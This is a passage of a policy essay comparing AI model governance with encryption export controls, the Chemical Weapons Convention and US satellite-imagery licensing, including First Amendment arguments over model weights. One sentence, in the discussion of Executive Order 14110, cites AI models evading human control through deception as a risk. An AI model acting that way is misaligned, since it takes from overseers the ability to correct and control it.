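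Leaked weights are the most difficult case. In 2023 Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and someone soon posted the weights on a public forum. Section 734.7 doesn't state who has to make the software public, so a lawyer could argue that the leak counts as publication. The better reading is that stolen weights stay subject to the EAR, because a thief can't waive the owner's restrictions on sharing them. Otherwise a foreign intelligence service could remove a file from American controls by stealing it and putting it online. The answer rarely matters for weights classified as EAR99, which seldom need a license.

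### The argument that weights are speech

If BIS required a license to publish weights, a provider would probably argue that weights are a form of code, that code is speech, and that the government may not require a license to speak.

The claim that code is speech is too broad. Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that the cases establish only that something can be both code and speech. He draws on law professor Orin Kerr's objection that anything can convey information about itself. Handing someone a padlock may be the best way to explain how it works, but that doesn't make selling padlocks speech.

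The most important step in the argument is the claim that weights resemble source code, and that claim is weak. Bernstein's source code filled fewer than four printed pages, and a trained reader could follow it. At five characters per parameter and 2,500 characters per page, the weights of a model with 500 billion parameters would fill a billion pages that nobody could read. Rozenshtein concludes that weights mainly serve to make a machine run. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, likewise treat sharing them as conduct.

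A provider could reply that researchers publish weights so that others can study them, and that scientific data can deserve protection even if people need software to interpret it. This is a good argument for protecting a model released as part of an experiment. Rozenshtein answers that most people who download a model want to run it, which is right about typical users but does not refute the argument for researchers. A court might protect some releases of weights and not others.

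The government would have more trouble defending the licensing process if a court did treat weights as speech. The judges in *Bernstein* looked for short, fixed deadlines and prompt court review. A letter forbidding a company to publish "until further notice", the phrase Lutnick used to Anthropic, would provide neither. Vagle recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system for weights, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech. BIS could, for instance, have 30 days to object to a release, after which the provider could publish unless the government persuaded a judge to stop it.

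A provider could lose in court even if what it publishes is protected as speech. *Karn* and *Junger* both point to the intermediate test from *O'Brien*, at least when the government is targeting function. *The Open Weight Paradox* therefore overstates the precedents when it claims that a restraint on publishing code must meet strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test. Rozenshtein cites a 2001 case in which the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against distributing it.

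Under *Junger*, the availability of rival models would matter. If a Chinese company had already published an equally capable model, the government would struggle to show that stopping an American release would directly reduce the danger. It would have a much stronger case against the first open model that could give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. A judge who followed *Karn* might not examine whether stopping a release would reduce the danger.

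Another First Amendment argument does not depend on weights being expressive. A model's outputs may be speech, or people may have a right to receive them, so a control on weights could restrict speech by taking away the tool that produces it. EFF made a similar argument against the June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models. Rozenshtein accepts that limits on weights could violate users' rights in some cases, but observes that most people use hosted models and don't need the weights. That answer does not help someone who needs to run a model privately or modify it. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* considers both theories as applied to SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, and calls the First Amendment criticism "quite weak", though its writers disagree about the bill itself.

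### How far the comparison holds

Encryption was mainly defensive. It could protect a terrorist's messages from the government, but it also protected everyone's bank details from thieves, so controls on it made ordinary users less safe. Frontier models can help attackers more directly by finding flaws in software or explaining dangerous biology. The difference is smaller in cybersecurity, where defenders use the same models to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them.

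Encryption methods were public, so a competent programmer in Finland could write a strong encryption program from a textbook. Producing frontier weights takes thousands of advanced chips, and only a few companies can do it. Export controls before release are therefore more practical for weights than they were for encryption, but only until someone publishes a comparable model. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, stresses that developers lose control once weights are public and that export controls work only at certain chokepoints. Just Security similarly argues that, for AI more broadly, export controls can buy time but can no longer determine who leads.

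Hess (2026) reports in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that American open-weight models are exempt from the government's new review process. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association. ECCN 4E091 also exempted published weights, as does China's draft.

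The encryption precedent therefore suggests that the United States will hesitate to restrict open models while foreign equivalents are available and American companies profit from openness. If it does act, it might start with a rule like License Exception ENC, which would require providers to submit a description of the model, wait a short time and report regularly. The government would get advance notice of new models, but providers would not have to test them for dangerous abilities unless BIS added that requirement.

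Lawsuits may not settle the constitutional question soon. In *Karn*, *Bernstein* and *Junger*, the government changed the rules before the courts had finished. Legion LegalTech dropped its suit in 2026 after Commerce withdrew the order against Anthropic.

The encryption precedent is a poor guide to what the government would do about an open model that made mass killing much easier. Officials in the 1990s feared that they would gradually lose intelligence as encryption spread, and they could relax the controls in stages while they watched the effects. A single release of weights could cause harm before anyone had time to change the rules.

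## Control by purpose: the chemical weapons precedent

American officials controlled encryption software based on what it could do, regardless of who used it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, covers chemicals that industry needs but that can also kill people, so its controls are based on what the holder intends to do with them. General-purpose models also have both useful and harmful applications, and several proposals for AI treaties borrow from the convention.

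### A weapon defined by its purpose

Under Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention, toxic chemicals and their precursors are weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and their types and quantities must also fit those purposes. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. The permitted purposes are peaceful ones such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that don't rely on toxicity as a method of warfare; and law enforcement. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) runs the convention's inspections from The Hague.

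The Chemical Weapons Convention treats any chemical that can kill, injure or incapacitate through its action on living things as a weapon unless its holder has a permitted purpose. It therefore covers even a newly invented chemical that nobody has listed, whereas a control list covers an item only after someone adds an entry for it. *New Perspectives on the Fight against Chemical Weapons* uses chlorine as an example. Chlorine is on none of the convention's lists, but a cylinder of it becomes a chemical weapon when a militia plans to release it over a village.

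Whether tear gas is lawful depends on who uses it and why. Police may use it on rioters, but armies may not use it as a method of warfare. The Australia Group (2026), an association of governments that coordinate their chemical export rules, condemned the confirmed use of riot control agents on the battlefield against Ukraine.

Inspectors can't see intentions, so the treaty's wording on types and quantities matters a great deal. Two tonnes of a pesticide ingredient in a shed with no equipment for making pesticide is harder to explain than 500 tonnes held by a pesticide maker that uses it every week.

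### What a chemical plant owes at each tonnage

The general purpose criterion covers far more chemicals than anyone could inspect. The convention therefore lists some of them in three schedules and sets reporting duties by quantity. Schedule 1 includes agents such as sarin, which countries may make only in small amounts for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. According to India's National Authority for the CWC, routine inspections for Schedule 2 chemicals start at 10 kilograms, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes a year, depending on the chemical. Schedule 3 chemicals have large industrial uses. Some plants that make unscheduled organic chemicals must also file declarations.

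Suppose a site makes phosphorus trichloride, which goes into pesticides but can also help to make nerve agents. The Australia Group's *Export Control List* (2025) identifies it as a Schedule 3 chemical. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the site's duties depend on its yearly output:

| Output | Declaration | Routine inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 25 tonnes | None for the site | No |
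| 150 tonnes | Owner, location, main activities, purposes, and output as "30 to 200 tonnes" | No |
| 250 tonnes | The same, with output as "200 to 1,000 tonnes" | Possible |
| 5,000 tonnes | The same, with output as "1,000 to 10,000 tonnes" | Possible, under the same limits |

Companies report to their own government, which sends the declarations to the OPCW. British companies follow *Annual anticipated electronic declaration for Schedule 3 Chemicals* (2025), under which they add up output across the whole site and submit nothing if the total is below 30 tonnes. Governments declare past production within 90 days of the end of the year and planned production at least 60 days before the next year starts. If a company later plans an extra production run, its government must declare it at least five days before the run begins.

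At 250 tonnes, the site enters a pool from which the OPCW selects sites to inspect at random, weighted by geography and by what it knows about each site. Inspectors give at least 120 hours' notice and stay at most 24 hours unless the host government agrees to an extension. They check the declaration and look for Schedule 1 chemicals, which the site should not be making. They can take samples, but they see company records only if the government agrees.

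Each country also has a yearly limit on inspections of Schedule 3 sites and sites making unscheduled chemicals. The limit is three plus 5 percent of the declared sites, or 20, whichever is lower. A country with 100 such sites would have at most eight inspections a year, or about one per site every twelve years on average.

The tonnage thresholds determine who has to report, not whether a chemical is a weapon. If the owner of the 25-tonne site intends to make nerve agent, the whole stock is a chemical weapon, even though the site has no declaration to file.

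### Export lists and site security

Under the convention, a member that exports a Schedule 3 chemical to a country outside the treaty must get a certificate in which the recipient government names the end users and promises not to pass the chemical on. The Australia Group, which consists of 42 countries and the European Union, has broader controls. Its members agree on export lists, and each member applies them under its own law. The lists include potassium fluoride, which is not on any of the convention's schedules, and corrosion-resistant reaction vessels that hold between 100 and 20,000 liters.

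The Australia Group's *Control List of Dual-Use Chemical Manufacturing Facilities and Equipment* (2026) covers technology directly associated with chemical warfare agents, including instructions sent electronically. It has no entry for AI models, but a member could treat a model's answer about making such an agent as controlled. Information in the public domain and basic scientific research are exempt.

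The Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015) include a catch-all for unlisted items. Member governments agree to require an export license for such an item when they have told the exporter that it may be intended for chemical or biological weapons. An exporter that already knows this must notify its government, which then decides whether to require a license. A model provider with that knowledge could therefore have to report a planned transfer of model weights that no control list covers.

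If one member of the group refuses to license a listed item, the others must consult it before approving essentially the same sale. This rule does not apply to refusals under the catch-all, so a customer who was refused a model in one member country could apply in another. The group discussed AI at its June 2026 meeting, but its closing statement announced no control on models.

None of these rules requires a plant to keep thieves out. In the United States, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) imposed that requirement from 2007. GAO's *Chemical Security* (September 2026) describes how the program worked. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) judged about 3,200 of the country's 45,000 chemical facilities to be high-risk, mainly because of the quantities and concentrations of chemicals they held. Each had to write a security plan that met 18 standards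 on matters such as fences, access and cybersecurity. Inspectors were supposed to visit every two years. Facilities also had to have people with access to sensitive areas checked against the government's terrorist watchlist.

CFATS's legal authority expired in July 2023, when the program was continuously checking about 500,000 people. Facility owners now decide how much security they need. CISA offers voluntary help through its ChemLock program, but its active staff for chemical security fell from 214 to 52 between fiscal years 2024 and 2025. GAO recommended that CISA develop options for voluntary checks against the watchlist, and CISA disagreed. CISA considers the loss of CFATS a serious risk but has not formally assessed its effect on security.

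CFATS is a better precedent than export control for securing model weights because its duties applied wherever a company kept dangerous material. A similar law could require a provider that never exports anything to protect weights in a California data center and vet the staff who can copy them.

### Fitting a model into the scheme

The Chemical Weapons Convention does not classify a general-purpose model as a weapon, since the model is neither a toxic chemical nor a munition. Article II also covers equipment "specifically designed for use directly in connection with" the use of chemical munitions. A program written only to aim gas shells might come close to meeting that definition.

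A law that copied the general purpose criterion would need its own list of permitted purposes, which would include almost everything people do with models. A short list of prohibited purposes, such as building biological weapons, would probably work better. Purpose would also be harder to prove than it is for chemicals. A surplus of a toxic chemical is suspicious because it costs money to make and store, but a provider needs no special reason to have a model that contains a lot of information about chemistry. The best evidence of purpose might be changes someone has made to the model, such as tuning it on nerve agent data or removing its refusals.

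Even that evidence can mislead. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by a group of expert advisers, describes an experiment with a commercial drug-discovery model. To demonstrate the danger, researchers adjusted the model to generate tens of thousands of molecules with very high predicted toxicity, some related to known chemical weapons. Under a purpose test, their altered model would be lawful even though an identical copy in a weapons program would be unlawful.

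The convention's thresholds measure what a plant produces in a year. For an AI provider, the equivalent may be how much its models are used, rather than training compute, which is the quantity threshold usually proposed. Neither measures danger well, because one correct answer given to someone who would misuse it could matter more than a billion harmless answers.

Declarations would be the easiest part of the chemical weapons regime to copy. Each year, a provider could report which of its models exceed the threshold, where it keeps the weights and what it plans to train next. It could give training compute in broad ranges, as chemical plants do for tonnage. A statement of purpose would add little, because a provider could accurately describe a general-purpose model's purpose only as general.

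Inspecting a model would be less conclusive than inspecting a chemical plant, where a sample can reveal a substance that should not be there. Inspectors would have to run the model and try to get dangerous help from it, and failure might only mean that their prompts were poor. Five days' notice would also leave plenty of time to copy the model file elsewhere and delete the original, though it may be too short to remove every trace of a nerve agent from a factory.

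A national inspectorate could draw on bodies that already test models, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation or Britain's AI Security Institute, but other countries would have little reason to accept its findings about companies from its own country.

### The end-use rules in the EAR

American export law already contains a weaker version of control by purpose. Section 744.4 of the EAR is a catch-all control for chemical and biological weapons. As printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), it applies to such weapons anywhere in the world and to any item subject to the EAR, so it covers model weights classified as EAR99. The convention requires the holder of a toxic chemical to have a permitted purpose, whereas an exporter may generally send an unlisted item to most countries unless it knows of a prohibited one.

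Section 744.6 may matter more for hosted models. eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* requires American people and companies to get a license before they "support" certain weapons work, and support includes any service they know may assist that work. Answering prompts would be a service, so a provider that knew a customer was designing a nerve agent would need a license even if hosted access is not an export. BIS's policy is to refuse the license if the help would make a material contribution.

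This rule also covers help with published weights. Suppose an American consultant helps a foreign laboratory install an open model, knowing that the laboratory makes biological weapons. Her work needs a license even though the weights are outside the EAR. The model's provider didn't know about this use, so it has not "supported" the laboratory merely by publishing the weights.

Section 744.6 also restricts support for military-intelligence users in countries including China and Russia. BIS can require a license by notifying a company that an activity "could involve" prohibited support. Lutnick relied on § 744.22 in June 2026, but a notice under § 744.6 might have avoided the argument over whether access is an export. BIS would still have needed to connect the service to weapons work or military intelligence, and most of Anthropic's foreign customers had no evident connection to either.

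BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (May 2025) explains how the end-use rules apply to training AI models for companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. Suppliers may need a license to provide advanced chips for that training, as may anyone who transfers chips already abroad to that use or helps in some other way. The requirement applies only if the parties know that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. BIS also said it might put foreign companies on the Entity List for training models that could support such uses, even if they had broken no rule.

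Under these rules, companies are supposed to judge a model's purpose before the model exists. Suppose a data center in Malaysia rents 500 Nvidia H100 chips to a Chinese company that wants to train a translation model. The Chinese company could later use the model to sort intercepted messages, and it may not yet have decided whether to. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) reports that BIS also published warning signs for chip sellers, which may include a customer's refusal to provide information. These documents are not regulations, as Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* points out, but they increase the checking BIS expects.

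For larger data centers, the November 2026 rule on remote use of chips avoids this problem because it depends on the customers' headquarters and computing power, which are easier to establish than a model's purpose. The 500 chips in Malaysia would be below the rule's threshold if the data center had no other such customers, so their licensing would still depend on purpose.

### Where the analogy breaks down

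Inspectors can track chemicals by quantity because production uses them up and shipping them reduces the seller's stock. If a plant buys 100 tonnes of an ingredient and its products account for only 90, an inspector can ask about the other 10. Copying model weights leaves the original unchanged, so an inventory can't reveal a theft, and deleting one copy doesn't show that the others are gone. Limiting the number of copies also does little, because anyone with one copy can make more.

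Purpose is also harder to establish for a model than for a chemical. A pesticide company generally knows why it has a chemical, but when a provider hosts a model, its customers decide what to use it for. A question about reaction temperatures could come from a pesticide chemist or a terrorist, and a terrorist could spread the work over several accounts so that no single conversation looked suspicious. Once the weights are public, the provider doesn't see the questions at all.

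The provider of a hosted model can log customers' prompts and look for patterns, which gives it an advantage over a chemical dealer, who rarely sees customers at work. The OPCW's advisers suggest that this kind of monitoring will matter more in chemistry too. Customers can already send experiments over the internet to automated laboratories without handling the ingredients themselves. When they combine those services with AI that plans how to make a molecule, records of who bought chemicals and equipment may show only part of what they are doing.

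The advisers list possible safeguards for vendors of AI chemistry tools, including checks on a user's identity and stated purpose, filters for dangerous requests, and tests before release. They also recommend that the OPCW develop indicators of misuse, such as unusual queries or sensitive queries made anonymously. General-purpose providers could adopt the same measures, but the recommendations are not binding. A user with a false identity or a plausible cover story could pass the identity and purpose checks, so the safeguards' effectiveness would depend heavily on what the provider noticed afterward.

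### Proposals for an AI inspectorate

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) uses the Chemical Weapons Convention as a model because it covers chemicals and factories with legitimate uses, even where production is easy to hide. The paper proposes the same combination of supply controls and inspections for AI computing.

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. Multilateral treaties used inspectors from an international institution 47.4 percent of the time, compared with 4.9 percent for bilateral treaties. The paper proposes a new organization modeled on the OPCW for any future AI treaty. It would continuously monitor power use, chip exports and cloud activity, routinely visit the most important facilities, and send inspectors when something looked wrong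 or a member asked. Unusual computing activity could trigger an inspection automatically, because governments have been reluctant to accuse a country that has a powerful ally.

Chips and electricity are physical, so tracking them is a sensible response to the copying problem. This would work much better for finding a large training run than for finding someone who misuses a finished model on a few machines.

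Andersson Sundén and colleagues raise three objections to the comparison. The first is that sarin has no civilian use, while the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. This overstates the contrast, because the convention's inspectors also visit factories that make ordinary industrial chemicals, though they have an easier task because they can test for a particular substance. The second is that international inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior AI engineers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Governments could close that gap by paying inspectors more. The third objection, speed, is harder to address. The convention's procedures from 1997 still largely work, but AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months, and inspectors' tests would have to keep up.

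Declarations also depend on honesty. Syria joined the convention in 2013, and inspectors spent years questioning gaps in its declarations. In May 2026, after the government that made them had fallen, the OPCW reported a significant discovery of undeclared munitions, chemicals and equipment from Syria's weapons program. A model's weights would be easier to hide from inspectors than these were.

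## Licensing the operator: the satellite imagery precedent

Companies that run imaging satellites resemble AI providers more closely than chemical plants do. They keep the valuable equipment and continuously sell what it produces to armies, newspapers and commodity traders. Since 1992, American law has required these operators to hold a license that covers domestic sales as well as exports.

### Who needs a license and what it requires

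The Outer Space Treaty makes governments responsible for authorizing and supervising what their companies do in space. For private imaging satellites, Congress gave that job to the Secretary of Commerce in the Land Remote Sensing Policy Act. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), part of the Commerce Department, licenses them through its Office of Space Commerce. That office's *Space Commerce Certification* (2026) describes remote sensing as clearly regulated and proposes a separate certificate for newer activities, such as manufacturing in orbit, that no agency clearly oversees.

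Anyone who operates an imaging system from the United States needs a license, and so does any American person or company that operates one from abroad. The operator is whoever decides what the instrument will photograph. NOAA's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020) gives the example of a satellite owner that sends its commands through another company's ground station. Only the satellite owner needs a license.

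Licenses are fairly easy to get. The Commerce Department has 60 days to decide and must presume that the applicant will follow the rules. According to NOAA, the Secretary of Commerce cannot refuse a license because of what the satellite can do or the risk it poses to national security.

Under eCFR's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), the operator then has continuing duties. It must report launches, signs of a serious malfunction or security threat, and insolvency within seven days. It must certify every October that the facts in its license are still accurate, get approval before changing any of them, and let inspectors in on 48 hours' notice. If a government asks for images of its own territory, the operator generally has to offer them on reasonable terms.

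### Three tiers based on availability

In 2019 the Commerce Department proposed sorting satellites into low-risk and high-risk groups. Companies replied that nearly all commercial systems would count as high-risk. They also objected to limits that their foreign competitors didn't face. For example, American companies could not sell radar satellite images finer than 0.5 meters, while some foreign competitors sold them at 0.24 meters.

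Commerce accepted much of this. When it had last updated its rules, in 2006, there were roughly 29 foreign systems. By 2020 more than 250 others were operating or planned. The final rule therefore sorts systems by whether customers can get comparable images elsewhere:

| Tier | Who else offers comparable images | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A source that Commerce doesn't license, usually a foreign one | The basic duties above |
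| 2 | Only other American licensees | The same, plus obeying temporary orders to limit collection or distribution, and getting the owner's consent before taking detailed pictures of another satellite |
| 3 | Nobody | The same as Tier 2, plus any temporary conditions written for that system |

The Defense or State Department can ask for temporary conditions on a Tier 3 system. Commerce is supposed to consider whether the government could deal with the risk in some other way, but it has to accept the requesting department's judgment on that question. It is then supposed to write the least restrictive condition that would work. A condition lasts up to a year, and Commerce can extend it twice. Any further extension requires a personal request from the Secretary of Defense or State.

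NOAA set the time limit because it expects foreign companies to copy a new capability eventually, and it wants the government to use the delay to learn how to protect itself. The first conditions expired in July 2023, and NOAA removed 39 of them, Breaking Defense reported. Defense Daily's *NOAA Eliminates Certain Restrictions on Commercial Remote Sensing Companies* illustrates the change with a radar image of a pineapple maze in Hawaii, which the American company Umbra released at a resolution of 16 centimeters, about three times as fine as the old limit.

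### A satellite that moves down a tier

Suppose a Colorado company launches a sensor that takes short-wave infrared images at 10-meter resolution, and nobody else in the world sells anything similar. The system is in Tier 3. The Defense Department asks for a condition that delays images of certain military bases, and Commerce puts it in the license for one year.

The condition expires, and a second American company starts selling the same kind of image. Both companies are now in Tier 2, which means they can sell freely but must be ready to stop if the government orders them to. Two years later, a Japanese company offers 10-meter infrared images to anyone who will pay. Commerce moves both American companies to Tier 1, where they no longer have to obey such orders.

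If the Japanese company then goes bankrupt, the Americans stay in Tier 1. A system can move to a higher tier only if its operator asks to change the license, for instance to add a better sensor.

Commerce looks at what an instrument can do and ignores the company's business plan. An operator whose camera can resolve 1 meter can't get easier treatment by promising to sell only 5-meter images. When Commerce compares two sources, it asks whether a customer would accept one as a substitute for the other, not whether they are equally dangerous.

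### Shutter control

A temporary order to limit collection or distribution is officially called a "limited-operations directive", though most people call it shutter control. Either the Secretary of Defense must decide that national security requires one, or the Secretary of State must decide that foreign policy does, and neither can delegate the decision. Commerce must then notify the operators immediately, even if it disagrees. It can take its objection to the White House, which has about seven working days to try to settle the dispute.

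Under an interagency agreement attached to the rule, such orders should cover "the smallest area" for "the shortest period necessary". Officials must also consider milder measures, such as delaying or blurring images. An operator has little chance of enforcing these limits, because the agreement creates no legal rights and the rule allows no administrative appeal on matters that involve military or foreign affairs functions.

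### What the government has done instead

As of May 2026, the government had never formally used shutter control, according to *Blind Spots* (2026), a feature in the *Columbia Journalism Review*. The government had restricted images in other ways.

In October 2001, as the war in Afghanistan began, the Pentagon bought all the available time on the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country in high resolution. KeepTrack (2026), a satellite-tracking site, notes that the purchase left news organizations with nothing to challenge in court. The purchase also compensated the company, which a government order would not have done. This method depends on having a single seller, and the Pentagon would now also have to outbid customers of European and Asian companies.

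To protect Israel, Congress passed the Kyl-Bingaman Amendment in 1996, which bars American operators from selling images of the country that are sharper than those available from commercial sources elsewhere. Licenses in every tier include this limit. Commerce kept it at 2 meters until 2020, then lowered it to 0.4 meters. A French company had already been selling images at about half a meter for years, which shows that an availability test helps companies only if officials keep their findings current.

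In March 2025 the United States suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images that the US government had bought, after President Trump paused intelligence sharing and aid. This didn't require licensing power, because the government was withholding its own purchases. CJR reports that American imagery companies then saw more interest from governments that wanted their own satellites.

The broadest restriction came during the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026. Planet Labs, a California company that photographs most of the Earth's land every day, first delayed new images of the region by four days, then by 14. On April 4 it began withholding them indefinitely, with case-by-case exceptions. Planet said the U.S. government had asked all imagery providers to do this, according to Shakil's *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold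 Iran war images* (2026). A competitor, Vantor, said that the government had not contacted it and that it was applying its own long-standing policy. Koettl, in *What U.S. Restrictions on Satellite Imagery Mean for Iran Reporting*, counts five American providers that cut off high-resolution images for customers who regularly publish them. Planet had restored its Middle East imagery by early July, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026).

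Breaking Defense's *Nowhere to hide* (2026) cites three industry sources who said that officials had quietly urged restraint without giving orders. The journalist Ken Klippenstein obtained written guidance that the Space Force had sent to satellite companies, and he argues that the companies comply because they fear losing government contracts. That is plausible, since a *New York Times* investigation found that American defense and intelligence work brings in as much as 59 percent of some operators' revenue (summarized in Рудич, 2026, *США ограничивают доступ к спутниковым снимкам Ирана и зон конфликта*).

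The request achieved more than a formal order could have, because shutter control doesn't apply to Tier 1 systems and an order would have had to be narrow and brief. According to Рудич, images of places outside the war zone, including Crete, South Sudan and an air base in California, also went missing. Sam Lair, a nonproliferation researcher, told CJR that a two-week delay would have been enough to keep Iran from using the images to choose targets, and that he doubted that an indefinite delay was needed.

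It is unclear how much the blackout protected American troops. CJR found no evidence that Iran had used images from American companies, and Iran had other sources. In May the United States sanctioned three Chinese companies for supplying it with imagery. The blackout hindered journalists more than it hindered Iran. GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) describes how reporters had used satellite images to help show that an American missile probably hit a girls' school in Minab, where about 175 people died. After the cutoff they turned to European satellites and even to Iranian government images. The *Washington Post* checked the Iranian images against older Planet pictures and found 217 damaged or destroyed structures at American military sites.

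### A license for hosted models

Congress could write a similar license for companies that host general-purpose models. The provider would need the license because it controls the model. Its customers would not, and neither would the cloud company that rents it servers, just as the owner of a ground station doesn't need one. The government could then restrict a hosted model without arguing that a conversation with it is an export. Commerce had to assume that such conversations are exports when it forced Anthropic to suspend two models for 18 days in June 2026.

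Suppose a provider develops the first model that can reliably break into hospital networks. The model would start in Tier 3, perhaps with a condition that only vetted security teams may use its hacking abilities for the first six months. If another American provider matched it, both models would move to Tier 2. The providers could then sell to everyone, but would have to limit access if the government ordered it in a crisis. Once a comparable foreign model was on sale, both models would move to Tier 1.

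The temporary conditions suit cybersecurity well, because hospitals and software companies could use the six months to fix the flaws the model finds. They suit biology less well, because the danger could be just as great when the condition expires. A year's delay won't give a country a vaccine against every pathogen a model might help someone design.

Crisis orders would also work differently for models. Delaying a satellite image of a convoy removes most of the danger because the convoy will have moved, but a model's instructions for making a nerve agent would be just as useful a month later. Temporary limits make more sense for short-lived dangers, such as a newly discovered software flaw that companies are rushing to repair. An order for the "smallest area" would mean the narrowest set of requests or users. Under that standard, the government could have asked Anthropic to block certain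 hacking requests from new accounts, but it would have had trouble justifying a ban on every foreigner.

Comparing models would be harder than comparing cameras. A camera's resolution can be expressed as a number, though Commerce also weighs other factors, such as how often a satellite passes overhead. A model might be ordinary at chemistry and far ahead of its rivals at hacking, so it would make sense to assign tiers to abilities rather than whole models. Officials should also test the model with its safeguards removed, for the same reason that Commerce ignores an operator's promise to sell only blurry pictures. These tests would still miss some abilities, because customers often get much more out of a model by connecting it to their own tools. Commerce's satellite assessments have a similar gap, since they cover only the satellite's images and not what customers could learn by combining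 them with other data.

### Open weights and monthly releases

Operator licensing stops working once a provider publishes its weights, because the government can't order thousands of unknown people to switch off their copies. A license could forbid publication while a model is in Tier 3, though the provider might challenge that rule under the First Amendment. The government could do nothing about foreign open models, and one strong enough would move every comparable American model into Tier 1. The rule against moving systems back up makes more sense for models than for satellites, because published weights stay available after their provider has disappeared, while a foreign satellite company can go out of business and stop supplying imagery.

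Frequent updates are a more manageable problem. A satellite's camera changes little after launch, so NOAA can reasonably require approval before an operator changes any fact in its license, and take up to 60 days to decide. If approval took that long for AI models, a provider that updated its model every month would submit a second version before getting an answer on the first. The license could instead list the abilities that matter and the highest level approved for each. The provider would test every update and apply for approval only if a result exceeded its approved level. The government would have to check some of the tests itself, since the provider would have a strong reason to report low scores.

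### The risk of favoritism

The 2020 rule makes it harder for officials to favor or punish particular companies. It sets deadlines, presumes approval and lets companies appeal their tier. According to the Office of Space Commerce's *Commerce Department Releases New Regulations to Support U.S. Leadership*, the government also may not impose additional conditions after issuing a license. Anthropic had no comparable protection in June 2026, when Commerce could change the list of organizations allowed to use Mythos 5 at any time.

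The protections are weakest in Tier 3. No one else offers what a Tier 3 company does, so officials write conditions for it alone, and the Defense Department's view of the danger is final. Officials could also be biased in deciding whether a rival's model is "substantially the same." They could help a favored provider by finding that a mediocre Chinese model matched its product, or hurt another by insisting its model was unique. Publishing the test results would make this harder, though some results might be too dangerous to publish.

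The Iran blackout is a reason to doubt that these protections would matter much in practice. They apply only when the government uses the license, and it got what it wanted from Planet by asking. A provider with large Pentagon contracts would be under similar pressure. A law could require officials to put every such request in writing and report it to Congress, which would at least let outsiders see whether the government treated competitors alike.

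### What happens when rivals catch up

The most serious objection to the tiers is that they would reduce a provider's safety duties as soon as a foreign company released an equally dangerous model, so the least careful competitor in the world would in effect set the American standard. A model that can help someone build a biological weapon doesn't become safer when a second company sells a similar one, and having both available may put the public in more danger.

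NOAA argues that restrictions on satellite images can't prevent harm if the same images are for sale abroad, and that they may encourage foreign competitors. This argument is persuasive when the aim is to keep something secret, because an enemy needs only one source, but less so for AI misuse, which also depends on how many people have easy access. Someone who would casually misuse a popular American chatbot may never look for a Chinese model and learn to run it.

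A better reply is to make only some duties depend on whether substitutes are available. Limits on who may use a model lose much of their value once a good substitute exists. Reporting incidents, testing for dangerous behavior and accepting inspections remain useful because they concern how the company runs its own system. The satellite rule partly works this way, since even Tier 1 operators must report malfunctions and admit inspectors.

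However, the 2020 rule also relaxed security requirements. Earlier licensees had to follow detailed plans for protecting their data. Tier 1 operators now only have to affirm that they can keep control of any spacecraft with propulsion, and can otherwise choose their own protections. NOAA reasoned that companies already have commercial reasons to protect their systems. That assumption would be poor for model weights, because the provider would bear only part of the harm if someone stole them. An AI version of the license should require weight security in every tier, at least until someone publishes an equally capable model and a thief would gain very little by stealing the weights.

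## Government review before release: the "covered frontier model"

On June 2, 2026, President Trump ordered a voluntary review for "covered frontier models", which are models whose hacking abilities exceed a secret threshold. The review is the closest thing the United States has to an operator's license for AI models, though a provider may legally release a model without it. Critics doubt that a leading provider can realistically do so, because ten days after the order the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

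### The "dual-use foundation model" of 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, created an earlier category, the "dual-use foundation model". The model had to be trained on broad data, generally without human labels, have at least tens of billions of parameters and work in many contexts. It also had to perform well at tasks that pose "a serious risk" to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify to do so. The order's examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control through deception.

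A model met this definition even if its provider had added safeguards. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could therefore have been in the same category, despite Fable 5's extra safeguards.

The order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president gather information from industry for national defense. Companies that were developing such a model, or planned to, had to tell the government about their training plans, who held the weights, how they protected them, and how the model performed in safety tests. They didn't have to wait for the government's answer before releasing a model. Until Commerce wrote a technical definition, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. BIS proposed requiring quarterly reports in September 2024 but never issued a final rule.

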